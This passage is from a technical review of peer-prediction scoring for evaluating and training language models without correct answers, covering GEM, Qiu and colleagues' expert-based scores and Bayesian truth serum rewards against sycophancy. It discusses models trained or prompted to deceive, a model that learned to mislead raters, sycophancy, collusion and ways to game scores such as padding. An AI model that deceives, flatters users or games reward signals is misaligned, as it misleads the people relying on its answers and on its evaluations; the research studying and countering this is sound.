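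They also did not test the most obvious attack, which is to pack a response with as many details from the source as possible, useful or not. The data processing inequality does not protect against this, just as it does not protect against the use of other side information about a peer. Training a model on such a score would encourage this strategy.

The scoring model also has biases. With GPT-4o as the rewriter, rephrasing and padding didn't raise GEM scores. When Xu and colleagues used Llama 3.2 90B instead, padding raised scores by 0.14 standard deviations and rephrasing with Llama 3.1 raised them by 0.12, while rephrasing with GPT-4o still lowered them. The scores' correlation with the instructor's grades fell from 0.43 to 0.27. GEM's resistance to manipulation therefore depends partly on the rewriting model, and the theorem doesn't specify how good that model has to be.

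Wording adds noise to the score even when the model is unbiased. The log probability of a review is a sum over all its tokens, most of which reflect the peer's phrasing. In the example, agreement on a flaw raises the score by only 0.69 nats. In Lu and colleagues' comparisons with GPT reviews, the difference in score between two reviews of the same paper had a standard deviation of 14 to 20. A designer would have to average over a great many reviews to detect a difference of 0.69.

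Xu and colleagues checked whether the model's probabilities are at least consistent. The probability of two reviews together should be the same whichever one the model reads first. Across 5,328 pairs, the probabilities computed in the two orders had a rank correlation of 0.94. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because long pairs of reviews are improbable in either order, so length alone would produce a high correlation.

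The rewriting step reduces the noise but also removes detail. Xu and colleagues instruct the model to turn each review into lines such as "The reviewer criticizes …" and to leave out the paper's topics, methods, findings and mathematical symbols. That suits a general comparison of conference reviews, but for a long proof it could remove the most important part. If one reviewer finds a real gap in the seventh step and another wrongly reports one in the twelfth, both reviews may become the same line about an error in the argument, and the reviewers would be scored as if they agreed.

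## Ranking and training models by how well their answers predict one another

GEM compares a model's review with one written by a person, so it can't score answers to questions that no person has answered. Qiu and colleagues use other models' answers as the reference instead. A model scores well if its answer helps a third model, which they call the expert, predict the others' answers. Qiu and colleagues use these scores to rank and train models.

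### Sources, targets and experts

In slides for a talk on this work, Qiu and colleagues start from a geometry problem: how many times does a circle of radius 1 rotate when it rolls once around a circle of radius 3? The correct answer is four, because travelling around the larger circle adds one rotation to the obvious answer of three, the ratio of the radii. The examiners got it wrong when the problem appeared in the 1982 SAT, an American college admission test. Someone who knows that the answer is four can guess that most people will say three, but someone who believes it is three is unlikely to guess that anyone will say four. A person who knows no geometry could therefore identify the better mathematician by checking which of the two can predict the other's answer.

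This only works if everyone is honest. If the designer paid people for predicting others well and for being hard to predict, they could make honest predictions but answer the problem at random. The solution in the slides is to ask each person only for an answer and have a third party use it to make the prediction.

Schoenebeck and Yu (2023), in *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question*, had already worked out the payments. The expert forecasts the answer of one agent, the target. It then sees the answer of another agent, the source, and forecasts again. Let Q be the probability that the first forecast gave to the target's actual answer, and Q⁺ the probability that the second gave to it. The payments are

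expert: ln Q + ln Q⁺

source: ln Q⁺ − 3 ln Q

target: 0.

Under the logarithmic rule, the expert does best by stating its real beliefs. The source can't influence Q, so it does best by giving the answer that most improves the second forecast. A random draw decides which agent is the source and which is the target. Lehmann explains that neither knows its role when it answers, so both have a reason to be honest.

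The factor of 3 makes the three payments add up to 2(ln Q⁺ − ln Q). On average, this total is twice the mutual information between the source's and the target's answers, given what the expert knows. Schoenebeck and Yu prove that honesty is a strict equilibrium, and that every other equilibrium has a lower total payment unless the agents merely relabel the answers. The method needs only three agents and one question. The agents must share a prior, but the designer doesn't have to know it, and the agents may differ in skill or taste.

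Schoenebeck and Yu's other version pays the target ln Q⁺ − ln Q, so the target earns more if the source's answer made its own look more likely. This rewards honesty because, by Bayes' rule,

ln [P(t | s) / P(t)] = ln [P(s | t) / P(s)]

for any two answers s and t. Paying the target for being predictable from the source's answer is therefore the same as paying it for helping to predict that answer. The identity depends on the logarithm. With the Brier score in its place, Schoenebeck and Yu give an example in which misreporting one of three signals earns 0.099 on average and honesty only 0.088. They also show that the Bayesian truth serum is a special case of this version.

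### The scoring algorithm

Qiu and colleagues have several participants answer each question, and let every participant take a turn as source and as target. For each pair and each expert, the source receives

score = ln P(target's answer | source's answer) − ln P(target's answer),

where P is the expert's probability. A participant's total is the sum over all targets and experts. They drop Schoenebeck and Yu's factor of 3, which gives up the guarantee about total payments but makes the scores more stable.

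Suppose the expert knows all the probabilities in the example of the two reviewers but hasn't read the argument. A reviewer who has seen a flaw expects 0.4 ln(0.4 / 0.2) + 0.6 ln(0.6 / 0.8) = 0.105 for reporting it and 0.4 ln(0.15 / 0.2) + 0.6 ln(0.85 / 0.8) = −0.079 for denying it. A reviewer who has seen none expects 0.008 for saying so and −0.141 for inventing one. Reporting a flaw has the higher expected payment whenever the chance that the peer reports one is above 0.262, the same threshold as under Miller and colleagues' logarithmic payments.

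In the experiments, the expert is a language model that reads a prompt about two students, Alice and Bob, who answer questions independently. The prompt shows three earlier questions with both students' answers, which give the expert some idea of how Bob tends to answer, followed by the new question and Alice's answer. The program computes the probability that the expert would write Bob's exact answer. It repeats this with a prompt that leaves Alice out, and Alice's score is the difference between the two log probabilities. Each answer includes its reasoning and typically runs to 300 to 1,000 words, so the score depends mostly on the reasoning rather than the final result.

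### What the theorems guarantee

Theorem 1 assumes that all participants and experts share a prior. If they are all honest, the experts' forecasts are the correct conditional probabilities, and honesty is an equilibrium for the same reason as under Miller and colleagues' payments. An honest participant's expected score is then the sum of the mutual information between its answer and each other participant's answer. By the data processing inequality, no other equilibrium can give it a higher expected score.

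The theorem applies this maximum to every agent, but its proof covers only the participants. The algorithm also scores the experts, by ln Q + ln Q⁺, so that a designer could train them to forecast honestly. With honest reviewers, an expert averages −0.500 − 0.473 = −0.973. If all reviewers always gave the same answer, the expert could predict it with certainty and score 0 instead. The experiments don't use these scores, so the gap in the proof doesn't affect them. It would matter if somebody trained one model to play all three roles, and the slides list training the roles together as future work.

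Theorem 2 drops the shared prior. It assumes instead that nature draws the priors of participants and experts independently from one population, and that two constants are finite. I₀ limits how strongly any two answers can be associated, and L₀ limits how much two priors can disagree about the probability of an answer, both on a logarithmic scale. Honesty is then an ε-equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than ε by deviating, with probability 1 − δ if the number of participants and the number of experts are both at least

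[16(I₀ + L₀) / ε] × ln[(I₀ + L₀) / ε + |A| / δ],

where |A| is the number of possible answers. The idea is that a lie tailored to one peer's beliefs stops paying when the peers are many and varied.

The theorem requires very large numbers of participants and experts. If there are only two answers, I₀ and L₀ are both ln 2, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, the formula gives about 11,500 of each. If answers can be any text of up to 1,024 characters, one of Qiu and colleagues' examples, the logarithm in the formula rises from about 5 to about 5,000. The theorem also omits a term in the proof that grows with 1/ε² and would raise the numbers further. The training test had four participants and one expert, and the theorem guarantees almost nothing for groups that small, although more participants and more experts did improve the results in other tests.

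### Training a deceptive model to be accurate again

Qiu and colleagues combined several standard tests into a set of 37,079 questions in 85 subjects. They turned multiple-choice questions into open ones and used the correct answers only to measure accuracy at the end. Four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2024, answered the questions. The researchers told one copy to give false but extremely convincing answers. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, which is about a sixtieth the size of each copy.

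The model to be repaired was another Llama-3.1-8B, which they first trained on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers, each made up of a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer to the same question, by direct preference optimisation. This method needs no separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer A⁺ relative to the rejected answer A⁻ by minimising

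−ln σ( β [ ln(π(A⁺) / π₀(A⁺)) − ln(π(A⁻) / π₀(A⁻)) ] ),

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the model before this training and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). The constant β controls how far the model may move from where it started. In both rounds of training, Qiu and colleagues adjusted a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model.

The training recovered most of the accuracy that the model had recently lost, even though the expert could hardly have answered most of the questions itself. It also worked better than the same procedure with an LLM judge that graded each answer from 1 to 10, even when the judge was Mistral-7B, a model about 50 times the size of the expert. But peer prediction training had little effect on a Llama model that had not been trained to deceive, so the experiment shows that the reward can undo damage, not that it can make an ordinary model more truthful.

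Direct preference optimisation uses only the order of the scores, so Theorem 1, which is about expected scores, doesn't directly cover it. Suppose four of the reviewers read an argument, and an expert with the right probabilities scores their reports. A lone "flaw" report scores 3 ln(0.6 / 0.8) = −0.86 and the others score −0.17 each, so training would favour "no flaw". If two reviewers report a flaw, they score 0.12 each and the other two score −0.51 each, so training would favour "flaw". A majority vote would need three reports of a flaw. When the four disagree, the higher-scoring answer is correct for 82% of flawed arguments and 85% of sound ones.

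An answer thus needs some support from other participants to score well, but a rare answer needs less than a common one. In the training test, three of the four participants were honest, so preferring the answers most similar to the others might also have worked. Qiu and colleagues compared the expert with LLM judges in this test, but not with a measure of similarity.

### Weak experts and strong deceivers

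Qiu and colleagues tested whether the scores distinguish honest answers from deceptive ones by giving copies of one model either an honest or a deceptive prompt. They tested Gemma-2 models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, using experts with 135 million to 7 billion parameters. They then measured how well a statistical model could use an answer's score to predict whether the answer was honest.

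LLM judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction worked well when the participants were more than 100 times as large as the expert. It became more resistant to deception as this size gap widened, a pattern Qiu and colleagues call inverse scaling. A group of experts also tended to do better than its best member alone, particularly if the smaller experts had more weight.

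Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror and the source to an informant. A juror who can work out the answer alone gains little from the informant. A juror who can't has to rely on the informant, and so can be helped or harmed a great deal depending on whether the informant is honest.

The example agrees with the first half of this account. Honest reviewers score 0.0276 on average if the expert hasn't read the argument. If the expert has read it as carefully as they have, they average 0.0169, because the expert can already predict part of what the target will say. If the expert knows whether the argument is flawed, the source's report doesn't help it predict the target's, and every report scores 0. Such an expert would be an excellent judge, but it can't use this score to separate honest reviewers from liars. The example doesn't explain why a weak expert should be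 good at using a long answer that it can't follow, and that has to be settled by experiment.

Two further checks address the worry that honest answers score well merely because they resemble each other and are in the majority. In one, Qiu and colleagues mixed Mistral, Llama and Gemma models, with three honest and three deceptive participants. In the other, the deceptive participant was MisleadLM, which Wen and colleagues trained in 2024 with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method of training on people's ratings. It had learned to mislead its raters without being told to. In both checks, smaller experts again did better. All the models in these tests date from 2023 and 2024 and are far smaller than today's leading systems, so it is unclear whether the trend continues.

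The pattern is also less regular when only two copies of a model take part, one honest and one deceptive. The table shows how often the honest copy scored higher, for three of the six participant models:

| Expert | Mistral-7B participants | Qwen2.5-7B participants | Qwen2.5-1.5B participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 53.1% | 67.3% | 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.7% | 74.1% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 70.2% | 44.3% | 62.4% |
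| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 78.8% | 76.9% | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 74.4% | 80.3% | 74.3% |
| SmolLM-360M | 71.7% | 78.5% | 65.5% |

The smallest experts did well against the 7B participants, but the best result in the table came from an expert almost five times the participants' size. A 3B expert did worse than chance on participants more than twice its size.

It is surprising that this comparison works, because Schoenebeck and Yu's identity implies that an expert with consistent probabilities, given only the two answers, would always give both participants the same score. The differences must come from something else. The prompt also contains the participants' earlier answers, and an honest participant's earlier answers may reveal that the other one lies. The expert's probabilities may also be inconsistent. The published algorithm also pairs each answer with itself, which the proofs leave out, and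 this would favour answers that the expert finds improbable. Mutual information is the same in both directions, so the differences can't be explained by the intuition that a better-informed source can help to predict a worse-informed target but not the reverse.

### When deceivers are no longer a minority

The same identity shows what the ranking depends on in larger groups. Take an expert with consistent probabilities that sees only the answers. Let a be the average score when one honest answer helps to predict another, b the average for two deceptive answers, and c the average for one of each. Leaving out the pairs of an answer with itself, the totals for four participants are:

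| Group | Each honest participant | Each deceptive participant | Honesty scores higher if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 honest, 1 deceptive | 2a + c | 3c | a > c |
| 2 honest, 2 deceptive | a + 2c | b + 2c | a > b |
| 1 honest, 3 deceptive | 3c | 2b + c | c > b |

A single deceiver loses if honest answers predict each other better than they predict lies, which is an easy condition to meet. When honest and deceptive participants are equal in number, the honest ones win only if their answers predict each other better than lies predict each other. That is plausible if the deceivers invent their lies separately, but not if they all choose the same tempting wrong answer. When most participants are deceptive, the honest one wins only if the truth predicts the lies better than the lies predict each other.

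With Mistral-7B as the expert and four Llama-3.1-8B participants, deceptive participants scored lower than honest ones when only one of the four was deceptive. They scored higher when two or three were, so training on those scores would have rewarded deception. With SmolLM-360M as the expert and the same kind of participants, honest answers still scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were.

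Qiu and colleagues also tested how a participant's score would change if it switched between honesty and deception while the others kept their answers. This test is closer to what the theorems address. With SmolLM-360M as the expert, honesty earned a higher score overall in every group, even when three of the four participants were deceptive. So a small expert can give a participant the right incentive even when its ranking of participants is unreliable. But direct preference optimisation on answers from different participants uses the ranking.

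Neither theorem rules out coordinated deception, and Qiu and colleagues leave collusion to future research. The slides propose large and diverse groups, possibly including people, as a protection against collusion. They propose the same remedy for cases where a participant has no reason to report something because nobody else knows it. The slides describe both proposals as "more like heuristics than robust solutions".

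### Honest answers and correct answers

A separate test asked whether the scores predict which answers are correct. The participants were four models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness for peer prediction, for an LLM judge of the same size, and for a method based on consistency:

| Size of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Consistency | LLM judge |
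|---|---|---|---|
| 135M | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 360M | 0.10 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| 0.5B | 0.19 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| 1B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3B | −0.04 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| 7B | −0.16 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

Peer prediction was the best method for experts of up to half a billion parameters. With a 7B expert, it tended to score wrong answers higher than correct ones, and the 7B judge had the highest correlation in the table. Someone with a competent judge and no reason to suspect deception would do better to use the judge.

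A statistical artefact explains only part of the shortfall. Qiu and colleagues attribute the low figures to the fact that a correlation between a continuous score and a yes-or-no label can't reach 1. But if half the answers were correct, the scores followed a bell curve and every correct answer scored above every wrong one, the correlation would still be about 0.80. The artefact also can't turn a positive correlation into a negative one.

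They prefer to compare average scores with average accuracy by subject. Each data point is one model's result in one subject, with Llama models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters as participants and Mistral-7B as the expert. The correlation is 0.50 overall, and the larger models generally score higher. However, it varies widely between fields:

| Field | Correlation between average score and accuracy |
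|---|---|
| Biology | 0.82 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 |
| Physics | 0.75 |
| All science, technology, engineering and mathematics | 0.66 |
| All other subjects | 0.33 |
| Humanities | 0.02 |
| General knowledge | −0.56 |

The figure for mathematics is encouraging for scoring long proofs. But averages by subject can agree with accuracy even if wrong answers often score highest on individual questions. The method also did best in fields where people can most easily check answers by other means, and worst in some fields where they can't. Qiu and colleagues suspect that models' priors differ less in the sciences, which would make the L₀ of Theorem 2 smaller.

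The choice of expert can reverse the sign of the correlation, so a designer can't just pick a small model and trust the scores. Qiu and colleagues recommend testing candidate experts on a few tasks with known answers and using the best one. This is sensible, but it reintroduces the need for ground truth, and the best expert on those tasks may not be the best on questions that nobody can check.

### Theorems about experts that adapt

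The proof of Theorem 1 relies on the experts knowing the participants' strategy. If the participants adopt another strategy in equilibrium, the experts interpret their answers in light of it. Reviewers who always report a flaw then score nothing, because their reports give the experts no new information.

The experiments use an expert that nobody has trained to do this. An expert with fixed probabilities would keep treating each report as honest. Reviewers who always say "flaw" would score ln(0.4 / 0.2) = 0.693 each, 25 times as much as honest reviewers. Always saying "no flaw" would score 0.061, more than twice as much as honesty. Both strategies are equilibria, because a reviewer who switched to the other answer would score −0.288. Honesty is still an equilibrium, but no longer the highest-scoring one.

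The three earlier questions in the prompt reduce this problem. An expert that sees the target report a flaw three times should predict "flaw" for the fourth question even before it sees the source's answer. If it gave "flaw" a probability of 0.9, the source could gain at most ln(1 / 0.9) = 0.105 by also saying "flaw", which is still almost four times the average gain from honesty. Models that learned a shared style of answering could benefit in the same way until the expert learned to predict that style.

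The training test gave the model little opportunity to find such strategies. Qiu and colleagues trained it on a fixed collection of scored answers, so it never adjusted to the expert's scores on new answers of its own. They read the outcome as evidence that the method withstands optimisation pressure, but repeated rounds of answering, scoring and training would put far more pressure on a fixed expert. Updating the expert between rounds would bring the experiment closer to the theorem. Schoenebeck and Yu suggest that rewarding the target instead of the source may be more robust when a learned model replaces the expert, which would also be worth testing.

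Computing time is a smaller obstacle. Scoring 37,000 questions for two 8B participants with a 7B expert takes 20 to 80 hours on one graphics processor, while an LLM judge takes 10 to 30 hours to grade a single model.

No independent replications appear to have been published. The closest related experiment is *Peer Predictive Self Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026), which trains three small models from different companies on one another's answers, without correct answers or a stronger teacher. An answer changes the model more when it fits poorly with the group's combined answer. Accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points. The gains show that models can learn from each other's answers in a field where peer prediction already worked well, but none of the three models was trying to deceive the others.

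## The Bayesian truth serum as a training reward

Mytsyk and colleagues want to reduce sycophancy without using correct answers or human ratings. They recalculate their peer-prediction reward from the model's latest answers at every step, whereas Qiu and colleagues trained on a fixed collection of scored answers. As far as Mytsyk and colleagues know, nobody had used the Bayesian truth serum as a reward in reinforcement learning before.

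### Sixty-four answers to one prompt

Each training prompt contains a true-or-false question and a statement by a user who has the answer wrong. In one prompt, the question is whether Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia, and the user claims to come from Erdenet and says that Erdenet is the capital. The model answers each prompt 64 times, with enough randomness for the answers to differ. Each response contains reasoning, an answer, and a forecast of the percentage of answers that will be "true". A program then calculates each response's BTS score, with α = 1, from the 64 answers and forecasts.

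The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), judges each response against the rest of its group. If r is a response's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the 64 rewards, its advantage is

A = (r − μ) / σ.

The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, with a limit on how much one step can change the model.

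The agents here are the 64 responses. Mytsyk and colleagues assume that training has left the model with a distribution of truthful answers to each prompt, from which each response draws its private signal. An honest response reports its signal. With probability λ, a response is sycophantic and reports the user's view regardless of its signal. The agents share a prior but don't know the distribution their signals were drawn from, so each agent's signal is evidence about the others' reports.

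These signals are unobservable and depend on the prompt as well as the question. Mytsyk and colleagues begin each prompt with a random role and goal, so the model may be told to play a conspiracy theorist who aims to be entertaining. An honest answer under that instruction may not be what the model believes.

### What the theorems prove

The first theorem shows that, with α = 1 and a group of any size, a response has the highest expected reward if it forecasts what it expects the others to answer. If a share λ of the group is sycophantic, the best forecast for the user's view is λ + (1 − λ)m, where m is the probability that another response's signal agrees with the user.

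According to the second theorem, a sycophantic response, which always gives the user's view, has a lower expected reward than an honest one if the group is large enough. When all its peers are honest, an honest response has an average reward of zero and a sycophantic one has a negative average reward. When part of the group is sycophantic, the average reward is positive for honest responses and negative for sycophantic ones.

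The third theorem covers groups in which every response uses the same rule to turn its signal into an answer. In a very large group, no such rule has a higher expected information score than honesty, and always giving the user's view scores zero. Reversing every answer scores the same as honesty, but a model that starts out mostly honest would have to pass through lower-scoring mixtures of honest and reversed answers before it reversed them all.

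These results compare the expected rewards of fixed strategies, so they don't show that training makes a model honest. Mytsyk and colleagues state that they have not proved that the updates reduce λ. The second and third theorems are exact only in the limit of very large groups, and 64 responses may be too few. The second theorem applies to unscaled rewards averaged over many questions, whereas GRPO rescales rewards separately for each question.

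### Why the forecasts must become accurate first

Suppose that 40 of the 64 responses give the user's view and that all 64 make the same forecast for it. The information scores are:

| Forecast for the user's view | Score for the user's view | Score for the other answer |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | ln(0.625 / 0.70) = −0.113 | ln(0.375 / 0.30) = 0.223 |
| 62.5% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | ln(0.625 / 0.50) = 0.223 | ln(0.375 / 0.50) = −0.288 |

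All 64 responses have the same prediction score, so those scores don't affect the advantages. Training therefore discourages the user's view only if the group's forecast for that view is higher than its actual share of the responses. The size of the gap between forecast and share makes no difference in this example, because GRPO divides by σ, the standard deviation of the rewards. With a forecast of 50%, the user's view has an advantage of 0.77 and the other answer has −1.29. Any forecast above the actual share of 62.5% reverses both signs.

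Well-founded forecasts can overestimate the share of responses that give the user's view, because each is made without knowing how the whole group is split. Suppose half of all responses are sycophantic, giving the user's view whatever their signal. On half the questions a quarter of the signals agree with the user, and on the other half three quarters do. By Bayes' rule, the best forecast of the share giving the user's view is 81% for a response whose own signal agrees with the user and 69% for one whose signal doesn't. On a question where a quarter of the signals agree, 62.5% of a large group give the user's view, but the geometric mean of the forecasts is 72%. The user's view then scores −0.137 and the other answer scores 0.310.

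On a question where three quarters agree with the user, the user's view accounts for 87.5% of the answers, but the mean forecast is only 78%. The user's view scores 0.116 and the other answer −0.533, so the reward encourages sycophancy. Averaged over both kinds of question, the total score is 0.043 for honest responses and −0.043 for sycophantic ones. Mytsyk and colleagues point out that this error occurs on questions where the model already tends to agree with the user, so giving the user's view does the least harm there.

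Early in training, the forecasts can be wrong in a way that rewards sycophancy. The model has to forecast what percentage of "people on Earth" will answer "true", but the program scores the forecast against the model's own 64 answers. In three published responses to the Mongolia question, the model wrongly answers "false" while forecasting that 95%, 50% and 95% of people will say "true". If all 64 responses forecast 5% for "false" and 40 of them answered "false", that answer would score 2.53 and the correct answer −0.93. The prediction score can correct this only by training the model to forecast its own answers instead of people's.

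Mytsyk and colleagues expected sycophancy to rise until the forecasts became accurate. It rose in four of the five runs that used BTS scores, peaking about halfway through the first pass over the training questions. They ran each experiment once, so the rise could be noise, and they did not directly measure whether the forecasts became more accurate.

### Results on one model

The main experiment used SmolLM3-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters. Mytsyk and colleagues drafted 1,000 questions with ChatGPT and checked them by hand, then used 800 for training, 100 for choosing when to stop training and 100 for testing. They asked each test question with and without the user's statement and counted how often the answer flipped. The flip rate fell from 23% to 4%. Accuracy rose from 80% to 93% with the statement and fell from 97% to 95% without it.

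They compared this with four methods that use the correct answers. One keeps GRPO but rewards correctness. Another, synthetic-data tuning, trains the model on examples where the correct answer doesn't depend on the user's opinion. Pinpoint tuning adjusts only the 32 attention heads (small components of the network) that contribute most to sycophancy, and SMART trains on reasoning paths found by a search. The table gives the flip rates after training, both when the model is asked only for an answer and when it is also asked for a forecast.

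| Training method | Flips, answer only | Flips, answer and forecast | Computation (10¹⁵ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian truth serum | 4% | 7% | 937 |
| GRPO with correct answers | 5% | 2% | 685 |
| Synthetic-data tuning | 1% | 2% | 11 |
| Pinpoint tuning | 3% | 19% | 11 |
| SMART | 17% | 16% | 110, without the search |

The serum did about as well as rewarding correctness, even though it never uses the correct answers. But it needed about 80 times as much computation as the two supervised methods, and training took 15 hours instead of less than three minutes. Most of that time was spent generating 64 responses to every question, since GRPO with correct answers also generates them and took 12 hours. Training on correct answers is therefore the better choice when 800 of them are available.

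With 100 test questions, the improvement is only 19 fewer flips, and differences of two or three points between methods mean little. The test also can't distinguish a model that keeps its own answer from one that has learned to contradict the user, because the user always argues against the correct answer.

It is also unclear how many of the flips were sycophantic. Mytsyk and colleagues publish four wrong answers to true-or-false questions from before or during training. In all four, the model rejects the user's claim in its reasoning and then gives "false" as its final answer. In one, it reasons that the claim that prenatal vitamins cause birth defects is false, and then answers "false" when asked whether pregnant people should take them. They interpret this as sycophancy that appears only in the final answer, but the model may have judged the user's statement instead of the question. That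 mistake would cause errors only on questions whose correct answer is "true", whereas sycophancy would also cause errors on questions whose correct answer is "false". Separate results for the two types of question would therefore help distinguish between these explanations.

### Results on other models

Mytsyk and colleagues repeated the experiment on four other models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. They also trained all five separately on five-turn conversations in which the user keeps objecting. The last column shows the average number of turns the model held its position before first giving way.

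| Base model | Flips, answer only | Flips, answer and forecast | Turns held, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 23% → 4% | 26% → 7% | 2.78 → 3.56 |
| Phi-3-mini | 22% → 13% | 26% → 14% | 3.10 → 4.14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 33% → 33% | 34% → 25% | 2.37 → 2.65 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10% → 12% | 10% → 7% | 3.52 → 3.70 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 16% → 19% | 20% → 19% | 3.19 → 3.81 |

When the prompt asked only for an answer, the flip rates of Llama, Qwen and Gemma barely changed. Qwen had little room to improve, but Gemma seems to have got worse as training continued. Its flip rate on the validation questions rose from 23% early in training to 34% later, so the table uses an early version.

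Phi-3 improved for a while and then collapsed, giving the same answer to every question. A model that does this never flips, so the automatic rule for choosing the best version selected a collapsed one with 49% accuracy. Mytsyk and colleagues replaced that version with an earlier one, which they chose by hand using the correct answers.

The gains in the conversations are more consistent, but they reflect more than honesty. The test counts an unreadable answer as giving way. SmolLM3's readable conversations about stereotypes rose from 59 to 76 out of 80, so some of its improvement comes from better formatting. In the debates, which make up a fifth of the test, a model succeeds by repeating its first answer, right or wrong. Choosing the best version also required knowing the right answers in the conversations that weren't debates.

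### Which part of the score does the work

Mytsyk and colleagues also trained SmolLM3 with different weights on the two parts of the BTS score. When the prompt asked only for an answer, the results were:

| Reward | Flips after training | Accuracy with the user's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Both scores, equal weight | 4% | 93% |
| Both, double weight on the prediction score | 2% | 94% |
| Both, double weight on the information score | 9% | 90% |
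| Prediction score only | 9% | 89% |
| Information score only | 47% | 49% |

When trained on the information score alone, the model collapsed onto a single answer. Suppose 40 of 64 responses give the user's view and all 64 forecast that 50% will. The view is more common than forecast, so it scores higher, and the training update makes it more common still. Once 60 responses give it and the forecasts are still 50%, it scores 0.63 and the other answer scores −2.08, a wider gap than before. The prediction score normally prevents this by rewarding forecasts that match the actual share of each answer. Without it, the forecasts can stay too low, and the leading answer keeps scoring higher because it is still more common than forecast.

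Once all 64 responses give the same answer and forecast it with certainty, they all score zero, so no response has an advantage and the model stops changing. This happened to Phi-3 with the full score too. A near-unanimous answer can still score well, as in one of SmolLM3's training groups. Of 63 readable responses, 62 answered "false", but the two published forecasts gave that answer only 43% and 40%. If the others forecast about the same, "false" scored 0.86 and the lone "true" scored −3.6. "False" was the right answer, but a wrong answer would have scored the same with the same responses and forecasts.

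It is harder to explain why the prediction score works on its own, because it rewards the forecast, not the answer. Mytsyk and colleagues suggest two reasons but test neither. The prompt tells the model that it will be rewarded for an answer that is more common than expected, which may discourage agreement with the user even when the reward ignores the answer. Or responses that give the majority answer may make better forecasts. GRPO reinforces the whole response, including its answer, so rewarding good forecasts would then reinforce the majority answer too. For SmolLM3, that answer was probably correct on most questions, since the model was right about three quarters of the time under pressure even before training.

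### Other peer-prediction rewards

The peer truth serum worked about as well as the Bayesian truth serum. It reduced flips by 15 percentage points when the prompt asked only for an answer and by 24 when it also asked for a forecast. The Robust Bayesian Truth Serum (Robust BTS) increased flips by 11 points on the first prompt and had no effect on the second. A version of Robust BTS with a fixed total payment made little difference on either prompt. Their guarantees would suggest the opposite, since Robust BTS has the strongest of the three and the peer truth serum has the weakest.

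Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that giving higher rewards for rarer answers reduces sycophancy. They argue that Robust BTS rewards matching a peer whatever the two say, and so never penalises a group that drifts towards the user's view. The scores for the group of 40 and 24 suggest otherwise. With forecasts of 70%, Robust BTS gives the user's view an average information score of 0.62 and the other answer 0.71. With forecasts of 50%, the averages are 0.62 and 0.37. In each case, Robust BTS favours the same answer as the original serum.

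The two differ more when the forecasts are extreme, as SmolLM3's often are. If everyone forecasts 99% for the user's view, the Robust BTS averages are 0.62 and 0.65, while the original scores are −0.46 and 3.62. The small difference between the Robust BTS averages could easily be lost in the noise from scoring each response against a single peer. Mytsyk and colleagues mention noise as another possible explanation, but testing four mechanisms on one dataset isn't enough to show which explanation is right.

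The success of the peer truth serum is also puzzling. The reward uses a separate R for each question, updated from the model's own earlier answers. Once R matches the current shares, both answers have the same expected payment. After that, the reward favours whichever answer has recently become more common, which may not be the honest one.

### Rewarding the majority answer

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which gives a reward of 1 to each sampled answer that matches the majority and 0 to the rest. They report that the trained model can become more accurate than the majority votes used to train it, and can come close to a model trained on the correct answers.

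For 40 responses against 24, this reward produces advantages of 0.77 and −1.29, exactly the same as the Bayesian truth serum produces when everyone forecasts 50%. On a question with two possible answers, rewarding the majority under GRPO is therefore equivalent to using the information score with every forecast fixed at 50%. Accurate forecasts allow the serum to favour a minority.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training on the majority answer makes a model certain of whichever answer it initially favoured, right or wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer earns the reward and gains votes over successive rounds. It proposes checking answers with an external tool, which is possible only for questions that a tool can settle.

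Majority rewards can also make a model give the same answer to different questions. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on science problems came to answer "0" to unrelated problems and still received the full reward. On a problem about a sugar solution, it worked out the correct answer of 68.4 grams but then gave 0 as its final answer. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) trained a smaller Qwen model on 64 multiple-choice questions, and it mostly settled on one letter for all of them. A bonus for exploration could prevent this collapse, but the same bonus was sometimes too weak to reverse it. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also reports sharp drops in performance for three Qwen models trained on mathematics with majority rewards.

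Researchers still disagree about when majority rewards work, according to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026). The paper examines whether reward errors across whole batches of questions push the model in the same direction. Sycophancy could easily be such an error, because deferring to the user is the same mistake on every question.

Mytsyk and colleagues present it as an advantage that the serum gives a unanimous group no reward, whereas a majority reward gives it the full amount. Under GRPO this difference has no effect, because equal rewards produce no update whether they are all 0 or all 1. The serum can help only while the answers still differ, and only if the forecasts are accurate.

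To their knowledge, nobody has tried majority rewards against sycophancy. That experiment would be the most useful addition to theirs. SmolLM3 usually answered correctly under pressure before training, so a majority reward might have removed many of its flips too. Without the comparison, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from rewarding surprisingly common answers and how much from reinforcing answers the model already gave most of the time.

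## Choosing among model answers without labels

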